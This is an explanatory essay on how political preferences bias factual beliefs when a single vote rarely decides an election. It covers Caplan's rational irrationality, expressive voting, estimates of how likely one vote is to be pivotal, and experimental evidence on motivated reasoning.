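# Motivated Beliefs and Expressive Voting: How Political Preferences Distort Factual Beliefs When One Vote Decides Nothing

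## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

People who want a government to adopt a policy tend to believe that it works, while people who dislike the policy tend to believe that it fails or that the problem it is meant to solve doesn't exist. Climate change is the usual example. A 2013 Gallup poll found that 78% of Democrats in the United States agreed that human activity is changing the climate, against 39% of Republicans. *A Model of Ideological Thinking* (Le Yaouanq, 2018) compares those figures with surveys of climate scientists, in which between 1% and 5% dissented. People's beliefs about what is changing the climate are correlated with their opinions of carbon taxes, even though the physics of the atmosphere does not depend on those opinions.

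Psychologists have long argued that wanting something to be true can bias a person's judgement of whether it is true. Economists add that a single vote is so unlikely to decide a large election that a voter's mistake about policy does that voter almost no harm. The economist Bryan Caplan gave the best-known version of this explanation in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. He called it "rational irrationality", meaning that people hold biased political beliefs because they enjoy them and their own mistakes do them little harm.

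### A factory and a vote

Suppose a town votes on whether to regulate a factory whose emissions may or may not be harmful. If they are harmless, leaving the factory alone is worth 10 to each citizen, in jobs and cheaper goods. If they are harmful, leaving it alone costs each citizen 10. Regulation brings everyone zero either way. The set-up is Le Yaouanq's and the numbers are only illustrative. (Real regulation reduces harm without removing it, as Le Yaouanq concedes, but the simplification does no damage to the argument.)

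Each citizen also likes or dislikes regulation itself, regardless of the emissions. If the town leaves the factory alone, a mild opponent of regulation, who finds officials meddlesome, gets an extra 2. A strong opponent, who perhaps owns shares in the factory, gets an extra 8, and a strong supporter loses 8.

The taste is part of a person's *preference over outcomes*, meaning what the person wants to happen. The *belief* is how likely the person thinks it is that the emissions do harm. At a 50% chance of harm, the possible gain and loss cancel, so the vote depends only on taste. At 80%, leaving the factory alone is worth minus 6 before taste is included. With taste included, it is worth minus 4 to the mild opponent, who now does better with regulation, and plus 2 to the strong opponent, who still does better without it. The strong opponent is not making a mistake, because they accept that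 the emissions are probably harmful and still prefer them to regulation. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and disagree about the policy, so a vote against regulation is not by itself evidence of a false belief.

The mild opponent's taste could affect her belief because one answer is more convenient for her. If the emissions are harmful, she must put up with either a regulation she dislikes or a factory that hurts her, whereas if they are harmless, she gives up nothing. Believing they are harmless benefits her even before any vote takes place, because she can already enjoy or dread what she expects to happen. Economists call this present pleasure or distress *anticipatory utility*. It causes the bias in Le Yaouanq's model and in Denter's (2024) model of climate policy, where voters who find the outlook grim may distort their beliefs when they receive bad news.

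Enthusiasts for government intervention are also tempted to deny evidence. An enthusiast would like the factory's emissions to be harmful, at least in the sense that harm would justify the intervention he wants anyway, so he would not welcome a study finding them harmless. Once Le Yaouanq allows for reassuring as well as alarming evidence, people at both ends of the political spectrum deny the evidence that does not suit them.

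A *motivated belief* is a sincerely held belief that the person's wishes have partly shaped. Beliefs can also shape preferences, so someone may oppose regulation because they have always thought factories harmless. The factory case excludes this by assuming that tastes are fixed separately from facts. In real electorates, the two are not so neatly separated, which causes much of the difficulty in testing the thesis.

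### What an unbiased reader of the evidence would do

Calling a belief biased requires some idea of what the unbiased belief would have been. The usual standard is *Bayesian updating*, which means revising a belief by the rules of probability, according to how strongly the evidence favours each possibility. A person starts with a *prior belief*, which is what they thought beforehand, and updates it on a *signal*, which is any evidence that bears on the question.

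Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 50% chance that a factory's emissions are harmful, and then a study reports that they are. Such studies report harm 80% of the time when there is harm and 20% of the time when there is none. If 50 of 100 such factories are harmful, studies will report harm at 40 of those and at 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 50 factories with reports of harm, 40 are harmful, so the citizen should move from 50% to 80%.

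The same calculation is quicker with odds. The citizen's prior odds are 1 to 1. The report is four times as likely if there is harm as if there is none. This ratio, called the *likelihood ratio*, measures the weight of the evidence. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

A neighbour who started out at 10% has prior odds of 1 to 9, and the same report raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The neighbour has updated correctly on the evidence but still thinks the factory is probably harmless and still disagrees with the first citizen. In *Key Insight*, a note on measuring politically motivated reasoning, Kahan rejects experiments that show only that people failed to change their minds, or that opposing groups failed to converge, because strong priors can produce both results without bias.

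On Kahan's account, bias enters through the weight a person gives to the evidence. A mild opponent who wants the factory left alone might decide that the study is worthless, giving it a likelihood ratio of one, and stay at 50%. Kahan calls this motivated reasoning if the person discounts the study because of what they want, and confirmation bias if they discount it because it conflicts with what they already believed. The two are easy to confuse in practice, since people who have reasoned from their wishes for years will have beliefs that match them. They are easier to distinguish on new issues, where nobody has much of a prior and so only the wish can affect the weight.

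Psychologists call this kind of wish a motive or a goal. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review that set the vocabulary for much later work, defines motivation as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. An *accuracy motive* is a wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. A *directional motive* is a wish to reach a particular conclusion. The same person can have both. The mild opponent probably wants to know the truth about the factory and also wants the truth to be that it is harmless. Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a case for it that looks reasonable to them.

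Writers on politics differ about where the directional motive comes from. Le Yaouanq attributes it to comfort about the future, Kahan to the wish to agree with people who share one's political outlook, and Caplan, more broadly, to the pleasure of beliefs that flatter or console. A single voter could have all three motives, but they respond to different remedies.

### Four voters who oppose regulation

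Suppose the alarming study comes out, the town votes, and four citizens vote against regulation. The table shows each citizen's taste for leaving the factory alone, the chance of harm they privately believe in, and the chance they report to a pollster.

| Voter | Taste | Private belief | Answer to pollster | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 2 | 50% | 50% | Against |
| Biased | 2 | 50% | 50% | Against |
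| Misreporting | 8 | 80% | 50% | Against |
| Expressive | 2 | 80% | 80% | Against |

The uninformed voter has not read the study because it would take an evening she could use for other things, and her vote will almost certainly change nothing. This is *rational ignorance*, which means not acquiring information because doing so takes more time or effort than it is worth to the individual. If someone gave her the study for free and explained it, she would move to 80% and change her vote.

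The biased voter has read the study. He found the sample small and the funding suspicious, and he says that the science is not settled. Giving him the study again would not change his mind. Caplan distinguishes rational ignorance, in which people tire of looking for the truth, from rational irrationality, in which they actively avoid it. With only one study to dismiss, this voter ends up undecided at worst. If he had a dozen studies, half alarming and half reassuring, he could credit the reassuring half and become quite sure that the factory is safe.

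That sort of confidence is Caplan's main reason for thinking that ignorance alone cannot explain voters' errors. In an essay for Cato Unbound, *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), Caplan points out that people who merely lack information ought to be agnostic, whereas voters who have barely looked at a subject hold firm views on it and get angry when someone contradicts them. The point is fair but not decisive, because people also pick up confident errors from sources they trust, without wanting them to be true.

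The misreporting voter believes the study. His vote also makes sense, since with a taste of 8 he is better off without regulation even at an 80% chance of harm. But he gives the pollster a false answer to support his side. Political scientists call this *expressive responding*, which means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's underlying perceptions. A reward for correct answers should lead him to report the 80%, but it would not change the biased voter's answer unless it made him reconsider his belief.

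Real respondents don't always fit these distinctions neatly. Graham and Yair (2023) studied the belief that Donald Trump was the rightful winner of the 2020 US presidential election, and found that people who professed it mostly meant it. They note that researchers have found strong evidence of expressive responding on some questions and none on others, and that a respondent can be sincere and still have doubts. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham 2026), a review of two decades of this research, calls for experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers, which the answers alone cannot show.

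The expressive voter believes the study too, and thinks regulation would leave her better off, even taking her tastes into account. But she votes against it because she enjoys voting against bureaucrats. *Instrumental voting* is voting to change the outcome; *expressive voting* is voting for the satisfaction of supporting or declaring something, whether or not the vote changes the outcome. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, who developed the theory, compare such voters to football fans, who do not cheer in order to win the match. This voter would switch if she learned that her vote would be *pivotal*, meaning that it would change which side wins.

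Caplan uses support for tariffs to distinguish expressive voters from biased ones. Expressive voters know that tariffs make the country poorer but support them anyway to show their patriotism, while biased voters believe that tariffs make the country richer. Caplan thinks biased voters are much more common, because few protectionists consider their policies harmful, and those who did would struggle to keep feeling good about supporting them. This seems right for most policies that people defend with arguments about results, though it rests more on examples than on measurement.

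The same person can hold motivated beliefs and vote expressively. Le Yaouanq's voters vote expressively because they get their satisfaction from voting for the policy they think best, but they judge which policy is best using beliefs they have already distorted. The expressive voter in the table votes against what he believes, which is a special case.

### The thesis, link by link

The biased voter is the one the thesis is about. It makes five claims:

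1. Preferences bias beliefs.
2. The prospect of costly mistakes normally limits the bias.
3. A vote carries almost no such cost.
4. Political beliefs are therefore more biased than beliefs on which people have to act at their own expense.
5. The bias affects policy.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person can accept some and reject others. Good evidence for the first, for example, would not settle whether elections play any role.

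The second and third give the thesis its economic content. Suppose the biased voter is thinking of buying a house next to the factory. If he is wrong about the emissions, he could lose his savings and his health, so he would probably read the study more carefully than he did before the vote. Caplan treats bias like any other good and claims that people consume less of it as its price rises. This is an empirical claim. Kunda reports many experiments in which raising the stakes of a wrong judgement made people think harder and reduced familiar errors, but also some in which it did not help, and one in which it made judgement worse. Those experiments mostly gave people no reason to want a particular answer, so they are indirect evidence about someone who does want one.

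Some accounts of political bias keep the first claim but drop the idea that people are more biased when they lose less by being wrong. *Self Deception as the Root of Political Failure* models people who want to feel good about the affiliations they have already chosen, and who discard free information that would spoil the feeling. In that model, giving each voter a greater chance of deciding the election does not necessarily improve the result. If that is correct, the house buyer and the voter differ in more than how much they lose by being wrong, and making votes count for more would be a poor remedy for the bias.

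The fifth claim depends on how the errors add up. Caplan compares biased beliefs to air pollution. A driver whose exhaust does a tenth of a cent's worth of harm to each of a million people, the driver included, has almost no private reason to stop, although the total damage is $1,000. Similarly, a person with a biased belief about the factory bears a negligible share of that belief's effect on the town. But unlike the harm from exhaust, errors in belief can offset each other. If enthusiasts exaggerate the danger about as much as opponents play it down, the town may vote much as it would have done with accurate beliefs.

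Caplan denies that voters' errors cancel out. He argues in *The Logic of Collective Belief* that competition for office makes things worse, because it pushes politicians to act on voters' mistakes and favours candidates who sincerely share them. But in *A model of voting with motivated beliefs* (2023), where two parties compete for voters who deny unwelcome evidence, the parties may appeal to different groups, depending on how far each group is in denial.

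Bias could also do harm without tilting the vote towards either side. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, model how voters judge a politician in office and find that directional motives weaken the connection between the politician's performance and what voters believe. A mayor would then get less credit for handling the factory well and less blame for handling it badly.

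## Why does a single vote give little reason to hold accurate beliefs?

If the mild opponent of regulation ran the factory town by herself, falsely believing the emissions harmless could lead her to leave the factory alone. At an 80% chance of harm, that would make her worse off by 4, even after counting her distaste for meddlesome officials. As one voter among thousands, she loses that 4 through her own mistake only if her vote changes the result. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, her expected loss from the mistake is 0.004, and even slight comfort from believing the factory harmless would outweigh it.

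### What a vote is worth

The usual formula for the value of voting is

pB + E − C

Here *p* is the probability that the vote is pivotal, *B* is how much better off the voter would be if the preferred side won, *E* is the satisfaction of voting itself, and *C* is the time and trouble it takes. A person who weighs these votes if the total is above zero. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published the best-known version in 1968, in which the satisfaction comes from a sense of civic duty. *Projecting Confidence* (2021), a study of how election forecasts affect the public, restates it. Without some such satisfaction, the formula implies that almost nobody should vote in a large election, because *pB* is less than the effort of getting to the polling station.

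Riker and Ordeshook wanted to explain why people vote at all, but a voter's reason to hold accurate beliefs depends on the difference between voting one way and voting the other. The cost of voting, C, is the same either way, so it drops out. Duty also drops out if a vote for either side fulfills it. That leaves pB and any extra satisfaction the voter gets from backing a particular side, and only pB depends on what the policies actually do. A sense of duty can therefore lead someone to vote in every election without her ever having more than pB at stake in whether her beliefs are true.

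### How often one vote decides

An American president needs a majority in the Electoral College, where states nearly always give all their votes to the candidate who wins the state. A single ballot can therefore decide the presidency only if the vote within the state is tied and the winner needs that state's electoral votes. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the probability of this for each state. They simulated the 2008 election 10,000 times using polls from late October, and a swing in one state tended to come with swings in others. They counted how often each state's electoral votes would be needed, estimated the chance of an exact tie in those cases, and multiplied the two probabilities.

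The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia and Colorado, but closer to 1 in a billion in New York, California and Texas. California had an 18% chance of being needed to decide the election, but it had so many voters that the chance of a tie there, if it was needed, was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire had less than a 1% chance of being needed, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie if it was, so a vote there was far more likely to decide the election.

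The chance that one vote is decisive changes from one election to the next. Gelman (2016) used a forecast by Pierre-Antoine Kremp to estimate that year's chances as 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and 1 in 3 million in Michigan, New Mexico, North Carolina and Florida. The estimate for safe states was again around 1 in a billion or lower.

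Some writers give far smaller probabilities of a tie. Brennan and Lomasky's formula treats the other votes like tosses of a weighted coin. If 100 million people each have an independent 51% chance of voting for the favourite, the favourite's share will be almost exactly 51%, and a tie is so unlikely that its probability has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. But nobody knows beforehand that the figure is 51%. Polls can be out by several points, and that uncertainty makes a tie a realistic possibility. In *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that Gelman's method may be right but complains that Gelman had not explained where the older formula goes wrong.

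The forecasting method looks better to me than the coin-tossing one for any election whose result is in doubt.

In lopsided races, the estimated chance that one vote is decisive depends heavily on assumptions about rare shocks. When Gelman and colleagues allowed for bigger surprises, their estimate for the District of Columbia rose from a number with 84 zeros after the decimal point to 2 in a trillion, while their estimate for Ohio barely changed.

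The philosopher Toby Ord found a simple lower limit on the chance of a tie, assuming only that the probability distribution of vote shares has a single peak. On at least one side of the 50% mark, the probabilities then never rise as one moves away from a tie, so a tie is at least as likely as the average result on that side. With *n* other voters, that side has about *n*/2 possible results, which together are at least as likely as a win for the underdog. The chance of a tie is therefore at least about twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by *n*. With 100 million voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, the limit is 1 in 250 million. The proof applies only to elections with a single count, so it does not cover the Electoral College, and the limit is very low when the underdog has almost no chance of winning. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will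 be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) gives California as a case where the chance of a tie is far lower than one divided by the number of voters.

Gelman and colleagues argue that the estimated chance of one vote deciding an election stays about the same when disputed counts are taken into account. They are answering the common objection that one vote never decides anything, because a result that close would go to a recount or the courts. Suppose that a candidate's chance of winning after any recount or lawsuit rises evenly from zero to one over a range of 2,000 possible margins. One more vote then adds only 1/2,000 to that chance, but the election is 2,000 times as likely to fall within the range as to end in an exact tie, so the two factors cancel.

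These disputes hardly matter to a voter who cares only about herself. Even if her vote has a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election, voting the right way on a policy worth $10,000 to her has an expected benefit of one cent.

### From ignorance to expression

Anthony Downs concluded in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters would not bother to inform themselves. If an evening's reading has a 1 in 10 chance of showing a voter that she is about to back the wrong side, and the right side winning is worth $1,000 to her, then with a 1 in 60 million chance that her vote decides the election, the reading is worth about a six-thousandth of a cent. If she spent the evening comparing used cars instead, she might save hundreds of dollars, because her choice would determine which car she got.

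This explains why voters know little, but it does not easily explain why they remain mistaken when information is free. The economist Donald Wittman pointed out in 1995 that voters receive enormous amounts of free information and can rely on third parties to vouch for political claims, much as shoppers do with complicated products.

A second argument concerns how people vote, regardless of what they know. James Buchanan observed in 1954 that shoppers get what they choose, whereas voters get what the electorate chooses. Brennan and Lomasky built their theory of expressive voting on that difference in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). A shopkeeper who refuses to serve black customers gives up the profit on their business, but he can express the same contempt by voting and give up almost nothing. Brennan and Lomasky describe this as a change in relative prices, far larger than those economists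 normally deal with, so they expect expressive motives to dominate in voting even if those motives are weak in markets.

They give the example of a referendum on war. Suppose war would cost a voter $10,000, and she gets some satisfaction from voting for national honour. She votes for war if that satisfaction is worth more to her than pB, the $10,000 multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the result. If that chance is 1 in 60 million, pB is a sixtieth of a cent. Every voter might reason this way, and the country could then go to war even though no voter would have chosen it if the decision were hers alone.

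Caplan credits Brennan and Lomasky with much of his own theory but finds their expressive voters odd. Few hawks would admit to themselves that war means ruin and peace means prosperity. They are more likely to believe that the troops will be home by Christmas. If a protectionist suddenly held the deciding vote, an expressive voter who knows that tariffs do harm could switch at once, while Caplan's voter would first have to stop believing that they help.

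The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Self Deception as the Root of Political Failure*, shares Caplan's doubt that people could feel good about voting for something they knew to be bad. This doubt is more convincing when people support a policy for the good it is supposed to do. Many people could feel good about voting to punish someone they dislike, even if they knew the policy was bad, as Brennan and Lomasky's example of a bigot shows.

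### A demand curve for bias

In Caplan's theory, people indulge in bias less when it would do them more harm. A surgeon might take pride in believing that he operates well when drunk, but acting on that belief would end his career.

Caplan draws this as an ordinary demand curve. The quantity is how far a person's belief departs from the unbiased one, and the price is the wealth the person gives up by departing one step further. Suppose someone would pay $10 for the pleasure of the first step, $9 for the second, and so on down to $1 for the tenth and nothing for the eleventh. If each step costs $8.50 in bad decisions, this person takes two. If each step costs $11, the person takes none and is perfectly rational. If bias is free, the person takes ten steps and stops, because an eleventh would add no pleasure.

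For a voter, the price of a mistake is p, the chance that one vote decides the election, multiplied by what the better policy is worth to that voter. Caplan treats p as practically zero, so the voter goes all the way to the tenth step of bias. The demand curve for bias can be steep or flat, and economists usually assume that people have no demand for it at any price. Caplan's most useful case is very close to that assumption: a person who would pay only a cent for the first step. In a shop or at work, where each step costs dollars, this person would be indistinguishable from a textbook rational agent, but could still hold wild views about trade as a voter, because those views cost almost nothing.

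Economists have objected that this requires people to work out the truth, compare it with a more pleasant belief, and then reject it. Caplan replies that people don't need to know the truth first. They can believe whatever feels best by default, while watching for questions on which a mistake would hurt them and thinking harder about those. His students get angry when he tells them that pushing up wages increases unemployment, but none of them asks for a million dollars a year on a job application. This example shows only that the students understand their own bargaining position. A student could consistently think that one overpriced applicant will be turned away and that a higher minimum wage would eliminate few jobs.

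### Voters who care about strangers

Most people care at least a little about others, which raises the expected cost they should assign to a mistaken vote. Suppose a false belief about trade leads a voter to back the wrong candidate, whose policy would cost each of 300 million people $1,000. If her vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, the mistake costs her about $0.00002 in expectation. The expected cost to the whole country is $5,000, because it would lose $300 billion if her vote were decisive. A voter who cares about a stranger's dollar 1% as much as her own should therefore treat the mistake as costing about $50.

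The result depends heavily on where she lives. The table repeats the calculation for different chances of casting the deciding vote.

| Chance of deciding | Example | Cost to the voter | Cost to everyone | Cost with strangers at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | New Hampshire, 2016 | $0.001 | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | New Hampshire, 2008 | $0.0001 | $30,000 | $300 |
| 1 in 60 million | US average, 2008 | $0.00002 | $5,000 | $50 |
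| 1 in 1 billion | Safe state | $0.000001 | $300 | $3 |

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting can be rational for people who care about others. The size of the country hardly affects their argument because, as Gelman explained in *Voting is Rational After All* (2008), the chance that one vote decides an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the total benefit rises in proportion to the population.

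Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, argues that voting is rational if the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by at least twice the individual's cost of voting, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens. The average American in 2008 easily met the second condition. Barnett argues against Jason Brennan and others, who think the chance is too small for even a very large payoff to make up for it.

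These arguments for voting also apply to beliefs, because a vote does good only if it goes to the better side. A voter with $50 at stake has some reason to read the study and a better reason to stop dismissing it, since that takes less time. So only a voter who doesn't care about other people loses almost nothing by being politically biased. This is a serious problem for Caplan's version of the theory, in which he rounds p down to zero because it is so small, since p multiplied by $300 billion is not negligible.

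Caplan's side can reply that voters have to notice what is at stake. Gelman, citing Caplan, grants that a perceived social benefit can determine people's votes even if they perceive it inaccurately. An altruistic protectionist might think his vote for tariffs is worth $5,000 to the country, and value a dollar to a stranger at 1% of a dollar to himself. If he gives himself a 1% chance of being wrong, he will put the expected cost of his error at 50 cents. His altruism gives him a reason to vote but little reason to check his beliefs. This seems right for someone who is already confident, but he was presumably less sure when he first thought about tariffs, and he had more reason to be careful then.

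Caring about others can even strengthen the bias. People enjoy believing in a policy partly because they like to think of the good it does, and someone indifferent to the poor gets no such pleasure from exaggerating how much a minimum wage helps them. Voters also have little chance to learn from the error, because the $5,000 is an average of one disaster and 59,999,999 occasions on which the mistake changes nothing.

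The example is also generous in assuming that one false belief is enough to switch a vote. Candidates differ on dozens of issues. If the belief about trade has a 1 in 20 chance of tipping the voter's choice, the $50 shrinks to $2.50. In safe states there is hardly anything left to shrink, and Gelman and colleagues accept that people there need some reason for voting besides changing the result. (A mistake about a major war could easily cost more than $1,000 a head, of course, which pushes the figure back up.)

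The altruism objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that voters have no reason to hold accurate beliefs, especially in swing states. It gives much less support to the claim that voters will act on that reason. Whether they are to blame for ignoring it is a separate question.

### Voters who overestimate their influence

The calculations so far use realistic values of p, but people respond to the chance they think they have. Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, measured this perceived chance directly in a laboratory. They divided 20 students at a time into two teams of ten. In each of 20 rounds, a student could buy a token for 18 cents, and everyone on the team that bought more tokens received $1. Buying a token stood in for voting, though the instructions did not mention elections. In four of the sessions, students first stated the chance that their own choice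 would be decisive, and earned up to ten cents a round for accuracy.

On average, students put their chance of being decisive at 33%, when the true frequency was about 15%. The gap narrowed with experience, and in one session it had closed by the last two rounds. Students who thought they were more likely to be decisive were more likely to buy a token, but not by as much as the theory predicts. Anyone who put the chance above 18% should have bought one, but only 52% did. Among those who put it lower, 40% bought one.

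Real voters may do worse, since they must estimate a much smaller probability and get no feedback after each round. But the error would have to be enormous to matter to a selfish voter. In the trade example, overestimating p a thousandfold raises the expected private cost from $0.00002 to just under 2 cents. For the voter who gives strangers' interests 1% of the weight of their own, the same overestimate raises the expected cost from $50 to $50,000. The objection that voters overestimate p is therefore weak against Caplan by itself, but strong when combined with altruism.

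Caplan doubts that people believe it when they say every vote counts. He asks how high a poll tax would have to be to cut turnout in a presidential election from 50% to 5%, and guesses a couple of hundred dollars. But refusing to pay $200 doesn't show that a voter thinks her vote is worthless, because a selfish voter who believed she had a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding an election worth $1,000 to her would pay only $1 to vote. It does suggest that few people both overestimate their chance of deciding an election and carefully weigh its effects on 300 million strangers, because anyone who did both would pay almost any tax. However, people who prefer a minor party often vote for a major one to avoid wasting their vote, which suggests they think one vote might matter.

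Voters may also exaggerate their influence without acting on that belief. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed people polls indicating that a race was either close or not close. Participants revised their beliefs and overestimated the chance of a very close result, but their turnout didn't change. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between polls and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs. If the evidence holds up, overestimating p probably gives voters little reason to hold accurate beliefs, since it doesn't even lead them to vote.

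### Why voters stop short of wilder errors

If holding false beliefs does voters no harm, it is surprising that they don't hold stranger ones. Cowen raised this problem in a review of Caplan's book, quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Myth of the Rational Academic*. Cowen observes that many people believe in astrology, yet few demand that their leaders consult the stars. He sees nothing in Caplan's theory to stop voters from indulging themselves until the consequences are dire.

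The post replies that outcomes may already be dire compared with what rational voters would have brought about. It adds that Cowen finds the public surprisingly sensible because its views resemble his own, but this resemblance doesn't show good sense if his views are biased. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't defend the theory, which predicts little if it fits both sensible and foolish voters.

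Caplan's better answer is that people want only some errors. People who hate Italian food don't gorge on free pizza, and voters who take no pleasure in astrology won't bring it into politics, however little the error would harm them. But Caplan has no independent measure of which beliefs people enjoy, so any error can count as something voters wanted and any accurate belief as something they didn't mind. To test the theory, someone would first have to establish what people want to believe and then check whether their mistakes match it.

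Other people's opinions also limit what a voter can comfortably believe. Caplan notes that a person with odd views about history risks losing the respect of others, although they punish deviance, so someone with accurate views among cranks would suffer just as much. Cowen thinks that conformity both encourages political irrationality and restrains it. If so, how much a voter loses by holding a political belief depends largely on the company they keep. Voters should then be biased toward the beliefs their friends approve of, which is a more specific prediction than Caplan's demand curve makes.

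### When a decisive vote makes beliefs worse

Downs, Brennan and Lomasky, and Caplan would all expect a voter to choose better if her vote counted for more. In Cowen's model of self-deception she might not, because people discard even free information that would hurt their pride in their attachments.

A voter who might decide the election has more pride at stake. She could study both sides honestly, but Cowen thinks this may only confuse her, and she may fall back on her old ideology so that whatever she does will feel right. She may well gather more information than before, but selectively. Cowen predicts that a typical voter in a decisive role would choose no better than voters do now, and might choose worse. He suggests that people can discuss politics reasonably only because their individual opinions matter so little.

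Cowen's similar objection to expressive voting is that people may take special pride in a vote that counts. The pleasure of expressing oneself may then fall as p falls, just as the practical value of a vote does. Brennan and Lomasky assume that this pleasure stays the same. If both values fall together, we can't tell from economic theory alone which motive will be stronger.

In terms of Caplan's demand curve, a decisive vote raises the price of bias and may also increase the demand for it. Bias grows if the vote adds more to the value of each step away from the unbiased belief than to its price, and shrinks if it adds less. The person who would pay $10 for the first step and $1 for the tenth takes all ten when bias is free. Suppose that holding the deciding vote makes every step worth $10 more in pride, but each step now costs $8.50. The first step is then worth $20, the twelfth $9 and the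 thirteenth $8, so this person takes twelve. If each step cost $15.50 instead, the same person would take only five.

Cowen relies on a few cases. Officials and judges reasoned like partisans during the disputed Florida count of 2000, presidents seldom admit their failures, and dictators rarely gather information without bias, even though no one has more power to decide outcomes. None of these people resembles an ordinary voter, and the way people are selected into politics may explain much of their partisanship. Experiments that vary a person's chance of deciding the outcome are a better test.

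Caplan's account of Stalin also separates having power from suffering for one's mistakes, which the cases above combine. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, a quack who rejected genetics, and Soviet farming suffered for it. Marxist philosophers objected to relativity and quantum mechanics too, but Stalin left the physicists alone because he wanted an atomic bomb and couldn't have one without them. He had the power to decide in both cases, but famine posed little threat to his rule, while a failed bomb would have deprived him of something he badly wanted.

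## How can wanting something to be true change what a person believes?

Nobody can change a belief at will, although Caplan's demand curve treats bias as something people can choose more or less of. If someone offered the mild opponent of regulation $1,000 to believe that her town has no factory, she could only pretend to. She could much more easily come to believe that the study of the factory's emissions was shoddy.

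Kunda's point that people need a reasonable-looking case explains the difference. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. She searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that she would have found different ones if she had wanted the opposite conclusion. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity". She can find some weakness in almost any study, but she has no such grounds for doubting a chimney she walks past every morning.

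Wanting something to be true often doesn't change a belief much. In 1959 Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith got students to describe a dull task as fun and exciting. Those students then rated the task only 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, compared with about −0.45 for students who had not had to praise it. In a later experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it.

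People don't always try to look neutral, though. *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning* reports experiments in which people judging others' beliefs asked for less evidence when a belief was morally beneficial than when it was morally risky. Sometimes they treated a belief's moral value as a reason to hold it. A voter who thinks it decent to believe that a poverty programme works may therefore feel less need for evidence that it does.

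### Where the bias gets in

People can avoid unwelcome evidence before they have to judge it. Bénabou (2015), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, describes investors who check their portfolios online much more often on days when the market is up. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, conclude that people generally prefer information that suits them, but that the size of this preference varies considerably between studies. People also read the other side's arguments to explain them away, so reading both sides doesn't prove that someone is open-minded.

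When people dislike where the evidence leads, they can demand more of it. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in 1992 by giving people a fake test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and watched to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

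The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes these unequal standards of proof as two questions. When people want a claim to be true, they ask "Can I believe this?" When they don't want it to be true, they ask "Must I believe this?"

Wanting a claim to be false can make people reason better about it. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave 44 students a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in emotionality. The students then had to test a rule about a group of monks and rabbis, such as that every highly emotional man among them had died early. Each of four cards showed one man's emotionality on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The visible sides read "high emotionality", "low emotionality", "early death" and "late death", and each student chose two cards to turn over. The correct choices were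 the highly emotional man and the man who died late, because only they could break the rule, but most people overlook the man who died late. When the rule implied an early death for the student's own type, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% when it didn't.

A partisan may find real flaws in studies whose conclusions she dislikes, but she is still biased if she doesn't look for the same flaws in those whose conclusions she likes.

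These experiments don't completely separate wishes from prior beliefs. Most young people are healthy, so a student who gets an alarming result from a paper strip has good reason to doubt it. William Klein and Kunda avoided this problem in 1989 by assigning the wish at random. Their subjects watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz, expecting to play either with him or against him. Those who expected to play against him thought him less able. They also found excuses to discount his score, believing that the average student was better at such quizzes and that luck mattered more. But they still rated him above average.

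Wanting something to be true can also distort memory. In a study that Bénabou describes, Chew and colleagues showed people questions from an IQ test they had taken two months earlier, mixed with some they had never seen, and paid them to recall how they had done. People were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right as to do the reverse. They also "remembered" answering 56% of the questions they had never seen correctly and only 9% incorrectly. The effect is much weaker for information in general, since people also have to remember arguments they plan to rebut. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered agreeable information only slightly better.

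Finally, people choose when to stop looking for evidence. An essay on Read the Sequences points out that experimenters usually hand people the evidence, whereas in real life a person has to gather it and decide when she has enough. Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards one at a time, and the cards strongly suggested he was unintelligent. People who disliked him soon stopped, while people who liked him kept turning cards in the hope of something better.

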